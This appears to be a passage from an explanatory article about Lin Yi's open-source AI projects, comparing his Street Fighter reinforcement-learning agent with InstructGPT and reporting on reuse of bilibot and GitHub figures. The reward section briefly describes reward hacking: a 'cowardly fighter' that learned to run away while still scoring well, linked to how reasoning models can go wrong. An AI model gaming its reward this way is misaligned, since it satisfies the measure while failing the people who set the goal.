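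The project also contains one of his few written remarks about an OpenAI language model. A small script removes all the line breaks and indentation from his code so that he can paste it into GPT-4 and ask for suggestions. He writes that GPT-4 understands code far better than humans and doesn't need the layout. The claim that it understands code far better than humans was an exaggeration in April 2023, and he may have meant it as a joke. Removing the layout is risky in Python, the language he uses, because indentation is part of the code's meaning. Without it, a reader can't always tell whether a line belongs inside a loop or after it. GPT-4 would have to guess from context, though it could often guess correctly.

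### A game's reward and a learned one

The Street Fighter program and InstructGPT use the same training algorithm, and the main difference is where the reward comes from. A game can calculate its reward exactly, millions of times, with very little computation. InstructGPT's reward model could only estimate what people would prefer, and it was often wrong.

The cowardly fighter shows that an exact reward can still encourage the wrong behaviour. The perfect record against the boss illustrates a separate problem. The goal was to win, and the agent did, but its training lacked variety, which a better reward would not have fixed. A language model that practised on a single maths problem could fail in the same way, by memorising the answer.

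Both lessons have become more relevant to chatbots since Lin Yi published the program. The checkable rewards used to train DeepSeek's R1 are more like the rewards in his Street Fighter program than the human rankings used to train InstructGPT. Knowing why the fighter ran away, or why it might fail against a new opponent, is a good start on understanding how reasoning models can go wrong.

### Reuse and GitHub figures

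Kadins' chatbot is the clearest case of someone building on Lin Yi's work. Kadins names bilibot's data folder as its source. The chatbot uses Qwen2-7B, a newer model with 7 billion parameters stored at four bits each, or about 3.5 gigabytes in total. Kadins recommends running it on a MacBook with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, which far more people own than a computer able to train the 32-billion-parameter original. Kadins also posted a second version and credited the same data.

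The Cantonese model, lilm, was built in nearly the same way as bilibot but with posts from a different forum. The resemblance suggests influence, but another team could have combined Alibaba's model and Apple's training example independently, since both were public.

Lin Yi released all three projects under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows others to copy and change the code, even for commercial use. It can't settle what rights the people who wrote the Bilibili comments have over their own words. Ecosyste.ms' pages for *street-fighter-ai*, *snake-ai* and *bilibot* give these counts:

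| Project | Created | Stars | Forks | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| street-fighter-ai | 27 March 2023 | 6,332 | 1,361 | 4 November 2024 |
| snake-ai | 25 April 2023 | 1,615 | 361 | 11 November 2024 |
| bilibot | 6 May 2024 | 3,181 | 369 | 30 March 2025 |

Any GitHub user can bookmark a project with a star in one click, so stars show interest but are weak evidence of the code's quality. A fork is a personal copy of a project. People often make one to change the code, though many never do. The two game projects have a little over one fork for every five stars, and bilibot has about one for every nine. Hardware may partly explain the difference, since Snake runs on an ordinary Windows computer and bilibot needs a Mac with a lot of memory.
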